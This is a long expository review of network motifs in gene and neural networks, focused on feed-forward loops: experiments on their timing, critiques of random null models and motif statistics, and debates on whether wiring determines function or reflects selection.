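The flagella example also depends on which regulatory links are included in the network. FliA is a sigma factor, so the circuit is not an FFL under the definition RegulonDB's curators use. A quantitative model of the flagella network had assumed that FlhDC and FliA both control every gene in Class 2, the group that contains *fliL*. *Comprehensive Mapping of the Escherichia coli Flagellar Regulatory Network* found that three Class 2 operons, containing ten genes in total, are not controlled by both. The behavior Kalir and colleagues measured doesn't depend on how FliA is classified, but it can't be assumed for every flagella gene.

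### A pulse and a faster start

In an I1 loop, X activates both Z and Y, and Y represses Z. When the signal arrives, the cell makes Z at a high rate β1. Y builds up meanwhile, and once it passes its threshold, the rate drops to β2. If the repression is complete, β2 is zero and Z disappears, so a lasting signal produces a single pulse. If the repression is partial, Z overshoots and then settles at a steady level of β2/α.

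Partial repression also makes Z reach that level faster. The usual measure of speed is the response time, the time Z needs to get halfway to its final level. A stable protein whose production rate stays constant takes one cell generation, whatever the rate is, because a higher rate also raises the final level. The I1 loop avoids this tie between rate and level. Let F = β1/β2 be the factor by which Y reduces production. If Z reaches the halfway mark before the repression begins, the response time is

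t_half = (1/α) ln[2F/(2F − 1)]

For F = 1 (no repression), the response time is ln 2/α, or one generation. It falls to 0.42 generations for F = 2 and 0.15 for F = 5. The drawback is that the cell makes more Z early on than it will eventually keep.

Weiss and colleagues had already produced the pulse in an artificial circuit. They wired well-studied transcription factors into an I1 loop in *E. coli*, with GFP as the output and strong repression of Z, and activating X produced a burst of fluorescence. But the circuit was built to match the model, so the experiment didn't show whether a natural loop with other regulation around it also produces a pulse.

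### The galactose genes

Mangan and colleagues looked for the faster response in the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest galactose. CRP is X, a repressor called GalS is Y, and the operon *galETK* is Z. CRP activates both *galS* and *galETK*. GalS represses *galETK* but detaches from the DNA when galactose is present. The natural system also has connections outside this loop. GalS represses its own gene, a related repressor called GalR acts on the same promoter, and the *galETK* enzymes break down the sugar that controls them.

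The group grew bacteria on a little glucose and plenty of mannose, another sugar. When the glucose ran out, CRP became active and the cells switched to mannose without pausing their growth. A GFP reporter recorded the activity of the *galETK* promoter every three minutes. With no galactose or galactose substitute present, the promoter's output reached half of its final level after 0.34 ± 0.04 cell generations, overshot that level, and then settled. This half-rise time corresponds to an F of about 2.4 in the formula above.

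Three comparisons make it likely that repression by GalS is responsible:

- The promoter of the lactose operon responds to CRP too, but CRP does not control the lactose repressor, so there is no FFL. With that repressor disabled, the promoter took more than one generation.
- D-fucose resembles galactose and detaches GalS, but the cell can't digest it. With enough D-fucose to saturate the system, the *galETK* promoter rose steadily, without an overshoot, and also took more than one generation.
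- A *galETK* promoter without its main binding site for GalS and GalR took about one generation.

At intermediate doses of D-fucose, the curve changed gradually from an overshoot to a steady rise, which the model predicts if the inducer progressively weakens the repression.

This is a much better test than a single comparison with another operon, because two of the three controls use the same promoter with the repression removed. However, the controls do not fully isolate the effect of the wiring, because D-fucose and the missing binding site remove the repression itself, while the distinctive part of the loop is CRP's control of the repressor. A strain that made a constant amount of GalS would test that directly. Mangan and colleagues argue that this design would respond more slowly, because it would need a weaker promoter to reach the same final level.

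Somewhat oddly, the speedup was clearest with no inducer, when the bacterium has no galactose to digest. Without inducer, the group measured steady-state promoter activity of 0.5 units on mannose and 0.4 on glucose, compared with 4.7 with D-fucose, with errors of about 0.1. The fast response is therefore a small rise above the background level. When the inducer is plentiful and the cell would presumably benefit most from making the enzymes quickly, the response has the ordinary speed. The loop might still be useful at low levels of galactose, where the overshoot persists, or the speedup may not be its main function. *The incoherent feed-forward loop can generate non-monotonic input functions for genes* (Kaplan, 2008) attributes a different behavior to the same loop, in which a gene's steady-state activity does not simply rise or fall as its input increases.

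### Why two types dominate

The experiments cover C1 and I1, which make up about two thirds of the FFLs in *E. coli* and more than four fifths of those in yeast. They show that these types can affect timing, but not that the types are common because their dynamics are useful. To explain their abundance, one would also need to know that the other six types are less useful, or harder for evolution to produce. Wall, Dunlop and Hlavacek (2005) still considered the functional significance of the FFL unclear. They had found I2 loops in *E. coli* whose two regulators respond to the same signal, while earlier theoretical work had assumed that each regulator responds to its own.

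The proportion of incoherent loops has changed with the database, from 15 percent in the 2002 network of Shen-Orr and colleagues to about 40 percent in the 2006 version.

Much of the pattern might follow from how regulators work in general. X either activates both of its targets or represses both in C1, C2, I1 and I2, while in the other four types it activates one and represses the other. The yeast percentages correspond to 26 C1 loops, 5 C2, 21 I1, 3 I2 and 1 I3, so X has the same sign on both targets in 55 of the 56 loops. If most yeast regulators are either activators or repressors, but not both, then C3, C4, I3 and I4 will be rare whatever they do for the cell. If it is also true that most regulators in the X position are activators, C1 and I1 will be the most common types. In *E. coli*, C1, C2, I1 and I2 account for only 72 percent of loops, which suggests that regulators with both signs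 are more important there.

Given this argument, the dominance of C1 and I1 is weak evidence for selection on their timing, particularly since one regulator with many targets can produce many loops that all have its usual sign. The argument doesn't explain why FFLs are so common.

Others have looked for an advantage that C1 and I1 share. Murugan (2012), in *Theory on the Dynamics of Feedforward Loops in the Transcription Factor Networks*, modeled the RNA copies as well as the proteins, and found that how long the RNA lasts relative to the target protein seems to affect response times less in C1 and I1 loops than in other types. C1 was also more robust to changes in other quantities, which Murugan suggests is one reason for its abundance. *Evolvability of feed-forward loop architecture biases its abundance in transcription networks* instead proposes that evolution can reach some types more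 easily than others.

### An explanation from information theory

Nandi, Chattopadhyay and Banik (2026), in *An information-theoretic perspective on feed-forward loop abundances in transcriptional networks*, try to account for the whole ranking of the eight types. The numbers of X and Z molecules in a cell fluctuate at random, and the mutual information between them is the amount, in bits, by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Z. With an approximation that treats the fluctuations as bell curves, it is

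I(X; Z) = ½ log₂(variance of Z / variance of Z once X is known)

They split this into two parts. For one of them, they imagine a reference circuit in which the indirect path through Y has its own independent copy of X, so that the two paths no longer share an input. The information that this circuit transmits is the pathway information. The difference between the real loop and the reference circuit is the interference information:

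I_int = I(loop) − I(reference circuit)

Under the conditions they consider, the interference is positive for coherent loops, whose two paths reinforce each other, and negative for incoherent loops, whose paths partly cancel. They propose that the size of the interference, ignoring its sign, tracks how common each type of loop is.

They began with one set of hand-chosen parameters. With these values, the ranking by interference resembled the ranking by abundance in *E. coli*, but the rankings by total information and pathway information did not. They did not find the yeast ranking in this manual search. The values are also hard to defend as a description of *E. coli*. The loss rates of Y and Z were 1 and 10 per minute, whereas Nandi and colleagues later adopted limits of 0.1 and 0.5 per minute as plausible for the bacterium. At a loss rate of 10 per minute, a Z molecule lasts six seconds on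 average.

The hand-chosen levels of X also largely explain why C1 and I1 rank highest. In the model, a one-percent change in the concentration x of an activator with threshold K changes its target's production by K/(K + x) percent. For a repressor, the change is x/(K + x) percent. Nandi and colleagues set x to 0.4 K, which gives activation a sensitivity of 0.71 and repression only 0.29. Interference is strongest when both paths are sensitive, so this setting favors loops in which X activates both of its targets. If X were well above its thresholds, repression would be more sensitive than activation, and loops in which X represses both targets would tend to have the advantage.

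Next, they ran an optimization to fit nine parameters to each organism, consisting of three loss rates, three thresholds and three average protein numbers. They ran it separately for each combination of organism, loop class (coherent or incoherent) and rule (AND or OR). Within each run, the four loop types shared the same parameters. They used the abundances to set targets for the interference. For incoherent *E. coli* loops, for example, the interference of I1 had to be 8 to 10 times that of I2, 3.5 to 4.5 times that of I3 and 4.5 to 5.5 times that of I4. The program penalized parameters that missed these ranges and ranked the rest higher if they gave stronger interference overall. Each case had 100 independent runs of 1,000 rounds, with 1,000 candidate parameter sets per round.

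The optimization found parameters that met the targets in both organisms, which shows that parameters with the right ratios exist within broad limits. That was not guaranteed, because when Nandi and colleagues repeated the procedure with total information and with pathway information, both versions missed the targets in several cases. The optimized interference values resemble the abundances, but this does not confirm a prediction, since the targets already contained the abundance pattern.

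But the same measure could be fitted to both the bacterial ranking and the different yeast ranking, so on its own it predicts neither. A further control would be to set targets from a shuffled ranking, say with C3 as the most common type. If the optimization could also match that ranking, the agreement with the real abundances would mean very little.

Some of the targets and solutions are also weakly supported. Yeast has no I4 loops in the data, so the ratio of I1 to I4 is undefined, and the required range of 50 to 100 is a choice rather than a measurement. Several optimized values are at the limits of the search range, so different limits would have given different solutions. For coherent *E. coli* loops with an AND rule, for example, the loss rate of X is at its minimum, while the loss rate of Z and the average number of Z molecules are at their maximum.

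Even if the prediction succeeds, it isn't clear why evolution would favor strong interference. Strong interference means that the cell transmits more information than with the reference circuit in coherent loops but less in incoherent ones, so the most common incoherent type loses the most information. The analysis also covers only steady conditions, so it doesn't address the delays and fast responses that Alon's group measured.

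Nandi and colleagues do not regard the old abundance figures as settled, and they accept that the balance of activators and repressors may contribute. They interpret their result as evidence only about why C1 and I1 dominate within their classes. They also suggest building the four coherent or the four incoherent circuits with matched protein levels and timescales, to see whether C1 and I1 have the strongest interference. That would test their model of the circuits, but not whether interference is why cells have so many C1 and I1 circuits.

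## Why the choice of random comparison network matters

Degree-preserving randomization keeps the number of arrows at each node and scrambles everything else. If a pattern is more common in the real network than in the scrambled versions, the cause could be anything the scrambling destroyed. The pattern may have been selected for its function, but the network's physical layout and history can also create patterns without selection. Within two years of the first motif papers, critics built networks that demonstrate this.

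### Networks laid out in space

Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, placed 900 nodes on a 30 by 30 grid and linked them at random, with a probability that fell with distance along a bell curve. They then compared this network with 2,000 degree-preserving randomizations, the usual test for motifs. The feed-forward loop (FFL), the bi-fan and the bi-parallel pattern were all significantly over-represented, with Z-scores above 2. Alon's group had reported the same three patterns as motifs in the *C. elegans* nervous system. The grid network's significance profile for three-node patterns also matched the worm's reasonably well, which surprised the researchers because they had not tried to model the worm.

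The grid has these motifs because two nodes close to X are also close to each other. If X links to Y and Z, Y and Z are likely to be linked too. Swapping arrows ignores position, so it links nodes at opposite ends of the grid as readily as neighbors. The worm's neurons also connect mostly to nearby neurons, so Artzy-Randrup and colleagues thought its motifs were more likely to result from local wiring than from selection.

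Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) published a *Response to comment on "network motifs"* in the same issue of *Science*. A longer analysis came from Itzkovitz and Alon, in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*, who calculated which motifs geometry produces by itself. For N nodes on a flat grid, with ⟨K⟩ outgoing arrows per node and connections that typically span a distance R, they found

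expected FFLs ≈ N⟨K⟩³ / (6πR²)

Without geometry, the expected number is ⟨K⟩³, so the layout multiplies the count by N/(6πR²). On a grid of 900 nodes where R is three steps, this factor is about 5. It grows with the size of the network, and similar factors apply to every pattern with at least as many arrows as nodes, so all such patterns are motifs in a large enough geometric network.

One test of the geometric explanation is whether the worm also has the other motifs it predicts, such as the three-node feedback loop. If three nodes all link to one another and each arrow is equally likely to point either way, six of the eight possible outcomes are FFLs and two are feedback loops. Geometry makes triangles more common but does not change this ratio of 3 to 1. In the full wiring of *C. elegans*, with 280 neurons and 2,170 connections, Itzkovitz and Alon counted 22 FFLs for every feedback loop.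 Among the strong connections, those with at least five synapses, they counted 40 FFLs and no feedback loops.

A defender of geometry could reply that signals in the worm flow mainly one way, from sensory neurons in the head to motor neurons. Itzkovitz and Alon therefore added a directional bias to their model. Suppose that nodes lie along a line, and that the bias multiplies the probability of a forward arrow by q and of a backward arrow by p, with p + q = 2. Their formulas then reduce to

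FFLs per feedback loop = 4/(pq) − 1

With no bias, p and q are both 1 and the ratio is 3. A ratio of 22 requires forward arrows to be about 21 times as likely as backward ones. That much bias would cut the number of two-way connections to 17 percent of the unbiased number, but the worm has many of them. For patterns without two-way arrows, the full network resembles the heavily biased model, but the network of strong connections does not. For one pair of four-node patterns, the model gives a ratio of 2 without bias and 0.8 with extreme bias, whereas the strong connections have a ratio of 0.08. Hubs cannot explain this difference, because the two patterns require the same numbers of arrows at their nodes.

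The sizes of the excesses also fit poorly. In two dimensions, the unbiased formulas give the bi-fan and the bi-parallel pattern a multiplying factor three quarters as large as the FFL's. But in the 2002 worm data, the FFL count was only 1.4 times its random mean, while the bi-parallel count was 6.5 times its random mean, even though the group tested four-node patterns like the bi-parallel against a stricter null model.

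Itzkovitz and Alon concluded that geometry alone does not explain the worm's motifs, and suggested that optimization for biological function explains the rest. The first claim is well supported, but the second doesn't follow from it, because ruling out one model without selection leaves many others untested. The biologists who mapped the worm's wiring in 1986 had already suspected that its many triangles came from dense local connections, and this probably explains some of them. The original test can't be used to estimate how many, because its random networks ignore distance.

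The objection about space is much weaker for gene networks. A transcription factor diffuses through the cell, so distance does not limit its targets the way it limits a neuron's connections. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues themselves called a spatial null model unsuitable for transcription networks. They took this as a reason to distrust comparisons between superfamilies of networks, because those comparisons use the same null model for gene and neural networks even though the two have different constraints.

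### Growth, modules and two-way arrows

Artzy-Randrup and colleagues gave a second example that is more relevant to genes. Transcription networks have hubs, and one proposed explanation is preferential attachment, in which each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. The researchers grew networks by two variants of this rule. The FFL was always significantly over-represented when arrows ran from older nodes to newer ones, but it was significantly under-represented when the direction of each arrow was random. Neither kind of network had undergone selection, yet the usual interpretation would be that evolution favored the FFL in the first and disfavored it in the second.

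Part of the difference comes from the direction of the arrows. If arrows always run from older to newer nodes, no path can return to its start, so every triangle is an FFL. With random directions, about a quarter of the triangles are feedback loops. An excess of FFLs is therefore ambiguous unless we know something about how the network grew. This does not establish that the *E. coli* network grew by preferential attachment, and new genes mostly arise by duplication, which has its own effects on motif counts.

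Modules, groups of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the rest of the network, have a similar effect. Suppose a network has 400 nodes and 1,600 arrows, placed at random except that 92 percent of the arrows stay within one of four equal groups. Each node then has an average of 3.68 outgoing arrows within its group. Because a random network has about ⟨K⟩³ FFLs whatever its size, the four groups together contain about 200 (4 × 3.68³). After the swaps mix the groups, the whole network has only about 64 (4³), with a standard deviation of about 8. The FFL's Z-score is therefore about 17, even though the arrows were placed without favoring any pattern.

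Simulated networks of this kind do get large Z-scores, which fall to about zero if the swaps preserve the groups. With real data, however, researchers have to find the groups first, and the groups they find depend on the algorithm. Dense clusters of FFLs may also help make a group stand out, in which case preserving the groups would hide a real excess of FFLs.

Randomization also has to account for two-way arrows. A random network with ⟨K⟩ outgoing arrows per node has only about ⟨K⟩²/2 two-way connections, and most nervous systems have many more. If a program swaps the two directions separately, it breaks up most of these connections, and patterns that contain them then look like motifs. Alon's group avoided this by preserving the number of two-way arrows at each node. Food webs pose a different problem, because swaps can produce a web in which a plant eats a predator. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues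 pointed out that rejecting such a null model shows only that food webs are not random, which ecologists already knew.

### Seven null models for one nervous system

In *Algorithmic Tools for Understanding the Motif Structure of Networks*, Chen, Matejek and colleagues (2023) measured how much the choice matters. They tested all 13 three-node patterns in one map of the adult *C. elegans* nervous system, with 219 neurons and 2,416 connections, against seven null models. The simplest null model places the connections at random. Others preserve degrees in various ways, and the most complex is a neural network that learns to generate similar graphs.

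The seven null models gave mostly different results, and only one pattern was significant under all of them, an FFL in which one of the three arrows runs both ways. The ordinary FFL was not significant under several. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because their map lacks several motor neurons, which often occupy the last position in the worm's FFLs. The FFL was also never a strong motif in the worm, so it is not surprising that it can lose significance with a different map and null model.

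*Stability from Structure* reports that in metabolic networks, too, the choice of null model significantly changed which patterns were enriched. When the random networks did not preserve degrees, many patterns received infinite Z-scores. This happens when a pattern's count is the same in every random network, typically zero, so the standard deviation is zero.

Chen and colleagues also developed a check for patterns whose copies nearly all lie in one small part of a network. One 15-node pattern occurs around 30,000 times in the yeast protein network, but all these copies together involve fewer than 30 proteins. The pattern includes three proteins that do not interact with one another and four that all do. The yeast network has a set of 12 proteins that do not interact with one another and a set of nine that all do. Choosing three from the 12 and four from the nine gives 220 × 126 = 27,720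 copies from a single structure. The FFL passes the check because 80 percent of its copies are spread over about 61 percent of the nodes.

### How much a null model should preserve

If each objection is that the random networks lack some property of the real one, an obvious response is to preserve more properties. Jamakovic, Mahadevan and colleagues (2009), in *How Small Are Building Blocks of Complex Networks*, did this systematically, with a series of null models for networks whose links have no direction:

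- Level 0 preserves the average number of links per node.
- Level 1 preserves the number of links of each node, as the usual swaps do.
- Level 2 also preserves how often nodes with given numbers of links connect to each other.
- Level 3 also preserves the numbers of triangles and open triples, sorted by the degrees of their nodes.

They applied the series to six networks, including protein interactions in yeast, flights between US airports, and a web of trust among users of encryption software. In the web of trust, no four-node pattern was significant at level 3. The random networks also matched the real one in larger features, such as the sizes of its communities and the distances between nodes. The results were similar for the other networks, except a power grid.

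A pattern that counts as a motif at level 1 can therefore be no more common than expected at level 3. Jamakovic and colleagues concluded that no null model is preferable a priori, and that any choice needs a justification. A stricter model is not always better, because at the highest level only the real network satisfies the constraints, so no pattern can be significant. Similarly, a model that preserves the number of triangles cannot be used to test whether triangles are unusually common. A null model should include the processes that a researcher wants to rule out, but not the effect under study, and separating the two requires knowledge of the biology.

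The bi-fan was still overrepresented in *E. coli* when Alon's group compared the network with random networks that had the same three-node pattern counts. But their null model was less strict than level 3, because it did not account for the degrees of the nodes in each three-node pattern.

### Problems with the statistics

The calculation can go wrong even with a suitable null model. In *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology* (2020), Fodor, Brand and colleagues examined the transcription networks of *E. coli* and yeast, and the metabolic network of *E. coli*. They used a standard program to generate 10,000 random networks for each.

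Converting a Z-score into a probability assumes that the counts in random networks follow a bell curve. Fodor and colleagues found *E. coli* patterns whose counts clearly did not, and they constructed networks in which the distribution has several separate peaks. When there are several peaks, a more extreme count can be more likely than a less extreme one, and a large Z-score has no clear meaning. They also cite a published study of fruit-fly proteins with a Z-score of 2,011.9, which on a bell curve corresponds to a probability of about 10^−878,959. But randomization could produce the real network itself, so the probability cannot be lower than the chance of drawing that network. They put this lower limit at 10^−20,538.

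The results can also fail to repeat. In four runs on the *E. coli* network, the estimated P for the same pattern ranged from 0.011, which misses the usual cutoff, to 10^−29. The program makes each random network by scrambling the previous one further, so successive networks resemble each other and 10,000 of them provide much less information than 10,000 independent ones. Its settings may have made this worse. With 1,620 nodes and 3,885 arrows, its three attempted swaps per node between recorded networks amount to about 1.25 per arrow, while Alon's group had suggested 100. Fodor and colleagues argue that more distant networks in the sequence can also be correlated, because the swaps may get stuck among a few clusters of similar networks.

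Testing many patterns at once also produces false motifs. With a cutoff of 0.01, testing all 199 four-node patterns should yield about two by chance, and testing the more than 1.5 million six-node patterns should yield about 15,000. A much stricter cutoff would help, but confirming a probability of 10^−10 by counting would take roughly ten billion random networks.

The tests for different patterns are not independent. In a network without cycles, the counts of the four three-node patterns can only change together, and Fodor and colleagues found correlated counts in both transcription networks. They showed mathematically that such correlations can occur even when every random network is equally likely, so the swapping algorithm, which others had blamed, need not be the cause. Several significant patterns in one network may therefore be a single finding.

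Finally, some programs report a pattern's concentration, its share of all connected subgraphs of the same size, instead of its count. The two measures can disagree because the total number of connected subgraphs also varies. In a network without cycles, each new FFL replaces three open triples with one closed triple, so the number of connected triples falls by two. Fodor and colleagues constructed a network in which one pattern's concentration rises exactly when its count falls, so the pattern can be a motif by one measure and rarer than expected by the other.

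They conclude that mainstream methods cannot distinguish spurious motifs from real ones. This seems right for searches through thousands of large patterns, but it is too strong for the FFL in *E. coli*. Alon's group estimated P by counting random networks, which does not assume a bell curve, and only four three-node patterns could occur. So neither the shape of the distribution nor the number of tests is likely to explain a fivefold excess.

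Fodor and colleagues also proposed a fix called anchored motifs. They count how many copies of a pattern have a particular node in a particular position, rather than how many the whole network contains. For three-node patterns and a simple null model, they can calculate the distribution of each count accurately enough to get reliable probabilities, and can predict the correlations between patterns.

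### Fitting all the patterns together

Another approach is to replace the single null model with a statistical model that contains several explanations at once. Exponential random graph models, which came from the study of social networks, assign each possible network x a probability

P(x) = (1/κ) exp(θ₁z₁(x) + θ₂z₂(x) + …)

Each z is a count of some structure in the network, such as arrows, hubs or triangles, and κ makes the probabilities sum to one. The researcher estimates all the weights θ together from the real network, which avoids assuming that the structures are independent. A positive weight for triangles means that they are more common than expected from the other terms in the model. The model can also include facts about the nodes. For example, human proteins in the same part of the cell interact more often, but triangles remain over-represented in a network of these proteins after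 the model accounts for this.

The original conclusions about the *E. coli* and yeast networks that Alon's group used hold up well in models of this kind. In both organisms, if X regulates Y and Y regulates Z, a direct arrow from X to Z is more likely than the rest of the model predicts. The bi-fan is also far more common in the real networks than in simulations from the fitted models, which already include the tendency to form FFLs. The simulated networks have almost no feedback loops, like the randomized networks of 2002, even though the models have no term that discourages them.

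A positive weight in this method describes how arrows form, so it is only indirect evidence about the motif as a unit. Estimating the weights is slow and sometimes fails, as it did for a 579-node *C. elegans* network when the model included triangles. Like any null model, the method can account only for the explanations that someone has built into it.

### Motifs as a shorter description

Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard (2023), in *Compression-based inference of network motif sets*, avoid fixing a null model in advance. Their method looks for the shortest complete description of a network. If a pattern recurs often enough, one can define it once and then refer to it, much as a program shortens a text file by replacing a repeated phrase with a symbol. The total length in bits is

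L(G, θ) = −log₂ P_θ(G) + L(θ)

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the network G using a model, and the second is the number needed to describe the model itself. A more complicated model therefore reduces the total only if it saves more bits in the first term than it adds to the second.

The algorithm contracts one copy of a pattern at a time into a single "supernode". The description then omits the arrows inside the copy but must include the information needed to reconstruct the copy. Naming one of the 9,579 candidate patterns takes about 13 bits. For an FFL, another 2.6 bits specify which of the three nodes is X, which is Y and which is Z, and further bits record how each node connects to the rest of the network. The algorithm keeps contracting the copy that saves the most bits, then selects the point at which the whole description was shortest.

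Bénichou and colleagues must also describe the remaining network, and they try four ways of doing so, with and without fixed degrees and with and without separate treatment of two-way arrows. They also test versions without any motifs. If a description with motifs is K bits shorter than the best one without, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 2^−K, or about one in a thousand for ten bits. This bound does not strictly hold here because the motif-free model has parameters of its own.

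Bénichou and colleagues applied the method to nervous systems from *C. elegans*, fruit flies, a marine worm and the larva of a sea squirt. All of them were compressible, and the larger ones were generally more so. The method found motifs in most of them, but no significant evidence of any in several of the smaller ones. The motifs it found tended to be densely connected.

These results do not settle whether the distance between neurons could explain the patterns instead of motifs. None of the four descriptions includes the positions of neurons, and local wiring would produce dense patterns. The method removes the need to choose between degrees and two-way arrows as the baseline, but it could test distance as an explanation only if distance were among the options.

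This method also defines a motif differently. Contracted copies cannot share nodes, so the method favors patterns with many copies that don't overlap. The FFLs in the 2002 *E. coli* network have only ten different regulators in the X position, so the algorithm could contract at most ten of them. A pattern could therefore pass the original test easily and still save too few bits to count as a motif under this method.

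## Whether a wiring pattern fixes its function, and how patterns become common

The excess of feed-forward loops (FFLs) in *E. coli* holds up against most of the objections to the original null model. But a pattern can be more common than expected by chance without having one particular function, and even if it has a function, that may not be why it became common. Biologists often merge claims about how common a pattern is, what it does, and why it became common. A recent review, *Network hypermotifs in biological systems*, introduces motifs as "recurrent, functionally significant patterns", which makes function part of the definition.

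### The bi-fan has no characteristic behavior

Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, modeled the bi-fan, a pattern in which two regulators share two targets. From examples in the yeast network, they identified four versions that differ in which arrows activate and which repress. All four arrows activate in one version, while in each of the other three at least one target has both an activator and a repressor. They described each version with about 30 differential equations covering how regulators bind to DNA and how RNA and protein are produced. They simulated constant inputs, one-hour pulses of both inputs together, and one-hour pulses of one input after the other.

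With constant inputs and the same rate constants throughout, one of the mixed-sign versions of the bi-fan passed its two inputs through to its two outputs. The version with four activating arrows acted as an AND gate. When Ingram and his coauthors instead assumed that either activator was enough to switch a target on, the same circuit became an OR gate. With pulsed inputs, the versions also differed in the size, steepness and timing of their responses, which depended heavily on the rate constants. Ingram and his coauthors concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behavior.

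Alon's group already treats the eight signed types of FFL separately, so differences between them are not much of a problem for the group. The AND and OR versions are a bigger problem because even a diagram with all the signs would not distinguish them, as with the arabinose and flagella loops. The measurements on those two systems still hold, but they don't show how a loop behaves when nobody has measured its input rule.

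### Every possible three-gene circuit

Payne and Wagner (2015), in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, tested how general the problem is by enumerating all circuits of three genes in a simple model. Each gene is either on or off. Each gene has a table that gives its next state for each of the eight possible states of the circuit, so three genes need 24 entries, and there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 circuits. An arrow runs from one gene to another if the first gene's state ever affects the second gene's next state. If we ignore the genes' names, the circuits have 104 different wirings, including those with self-regulation.

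Payne and Wagner defined a function as a starting state paired with the steady state that the circuit reaches from it. They also counted as a function any combination of these pairs that a single circuit can realize, as long as the steady states are all different. This gives 32,399 functions. Every wiring can perform at least 12 of them, the median wiring can perform 994, and the wiring with all possible arrows can perform 28,990. Most functions (77 percent) can be performed by more than one wiring.

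The FFL can perform 64 functions, but three genes with no arrows between them can perform exactly the same 64. X has no inputs in the model, so its table sets it to a fixed value after one step. Y then settles, followed by Z. Each FFL circuit therefore reaches a single steady state from all eight starting states. Different tables can produce any of the eight steady states, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of starting and steady states. This definition of function is too coarse to test whether the FFL filters out short signals. Payne and Wagner acknowledge that their model has no production or degradation rates and so cannot represent a delay or a faster response.

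The large averages also mostly describe circuits that are not FFLs. In an FFL, X and Y each have two suitable tables, and Z has ten that depend on both of its inputs. The genes can be assigned to the three positions in six ways, so only 240 (2 × 2 × 10 × 6) of the nearly 17 million circuits are FFLs.

They conclude that, regardless of these details, even a proven history of selection for a wiring with several possible functions would not reveal which function selection favored. They also found that function constrains wiring more when a circuit must do more. On average, 89 percent of the wirings can perform a given single function, but only 42 percent can perform a given pair. A gene circuit that has to work in several tissues or conditions may therefore have far fewer possible designs than the single-function results suggest.

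### What the wiring rules out

Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, studied the same 104 wirings but asked a more general question about their behavior. They divided each circuit's eight states into basins. A basin is a set of states that all lead to the same steady state or the same repeating cycle. If s_i is the share of states in basin i, the basin entropy is

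S = −(s_1 ln s_1 + s_2 ln s_2 + …)

It is zero if there is only one basin and rises as the states split into more basins. They also counted the different cycle lengths that each wiring can produce.

For the FFL, all 128 combinations of tables give a single basin that leads to a steady state, so S is zero. A three-node feedback loop has an average S of 0.364 and can produce cycles of length 1, 2, 3 or 6. In one example, the loop's eight states split into basins of one, one, three and three, which gives an S of about 1.26. With constant inputs, the FFL's wiring therefore prevents it from oscillating or remembering which state it started in, while some feedback loops can do one or the other.

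However, this property comes from the absence of cycles, so a simple chain or a regulator with two targets has it too. The property therefore can't explain why the FFL is more common than those patterns.

Ahnert and Fink also compared their measures with the Z-scores of the 13 connected three-node patterns in the four networks of the superfamily that includes the *C. elegans* neurons. They listed the patterns in a fixed order and correlated the change in Z-score from each pattern to the next with the change in each measure. The correlation was −0.79 for basin entropy and −0.82 for the number of cycle lengths, so patterns with fragmented state spaces tend to be rare. The reported p-values, around 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹², are too small because the comparison uses the same 12 changes in entropy once for each of the four networks, which were already known to have similar profiles. Selection against unstable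 circuits could explain the correlation, but so could any growth process that makes feedback loops rare.

The signs of the interactions narrow the possibilities further. In a coherent loop, both paths push Z in the same direction, so a gradual rise in X cannot first raise the steady level of Z and then lower it. An incoherent loop can do this, and an embryo can use one to make a stripe of cells that switch a gene on only at intermediate levels of a diffusing signal. Rodrigo and Elena (2011), in *Structural Discrimination of Robustness in Transcriptional Feedforward Loops for Pattern Formation*, searched the possible FFL designs for ways to place such a stripe precisely and found four, one for each incoherent type.

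Wiring can also make some functions more likely than others without guaranteeing any of them. *Evolvability of feed-forward loop architecture biases its abundance in transcription networks* estimates the probability that each type of feed-forward loop implements each possible function. The sharpness of the peak in a type's probability distribution correlates well with how common that type is in nature. These probabilities describe many hypothetical circuits, so an actual loop can still have one of the less likely functions.

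### Loops inside larger circuits

All of these models treat the motif in isolation, but Ingram and his coauthors warned that the rest of a real network will strongly influence the motif's behavior. A single additional arrow can change that behavior. In *E. coli*, the regulator Fur controls the genes *purR* and *pyrC*, and the protein PurR controls *pyrC*, which makes an FFL. PurR also controls its own gene. *Predicting synchronized gene coexpression patterns from fibration symmetries in gene regulatory networks* points out that *purR* and *pyrC* therefore both receive inputs from Fur and PurR, so in the model their activity rises and falls together. The usual explanation of the delay requires Y to build up before Z can start, but here Y (*purR*) and Z (*pyrC*) are synchronized.

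Alon's group left self-regulation out of the motif search, so the original counts do not distinguish between these two kinds of circuit. Self-regulation doesn't always have this effect. In the arabinose loop, AraC represses its own gene but helps activate *araBAD*, so *araC* and *araBAD* are not synchronized.

A loop can also contribute to a behavior opposite to its own. *A rationally engineered decoder of transient intracellular signals* describes a four-node circuit that responds only to short inputs. It contains a coherent FFL nested inside an incoherent one, together with positive feedback. On its own, a coherent FFL with three activating arrows and an AND rule ignores short inputs. Someone who found that loop in a database and inferred the circuit's function from it would predict the opposite of what the circuit does.

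Whether a motif works as a unit has to be established separately for each system. Carl Zimmer's 2006 account of the dispute, *If our genes are wired like circuits*, describes studies in which the major steps of information processing took place outside the motifs, and the motifs' genes mattered only as parts of much larger networks. That may be true of those systems, but in the galactose experiments, the speedup disappeared when Alon's group removed the repression inside the loop, although the rest of the network was still there.

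### Independent origins

Even a motif with a well-established function may have become common for some other reason. Conant and Wagner (2003), in *Convergent evolution of gene circuits*, tested whether a cell's many feed-forward loops (FFLs) are copies of a few original ones. Such copies could arise because genes often duplicate, as do whole genomes. Conant and Wagner counted two loops as descendants of a common ancestor if the genes in all three corresponding positions had similar sequences.

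Conant and Wagner found no shared ancestry among the 11 FFLs or among the 27 bi-fans in their *E. coli* data. In yeast, 43 of 48 FFLs had independent origins and the other five formed one family, which is barely more relatedness than expected by chance (P = 0.05). The 542 yeast bi-fans fell into 435 families, but yeast has so many duplicated genes that chance could explain this much apparent relatedness (P = 0.18). Conant and Wagner compared the circuits to wings and eyes, which evolved independently many times, and concluded that the result "makes a strong case for their optimal design".

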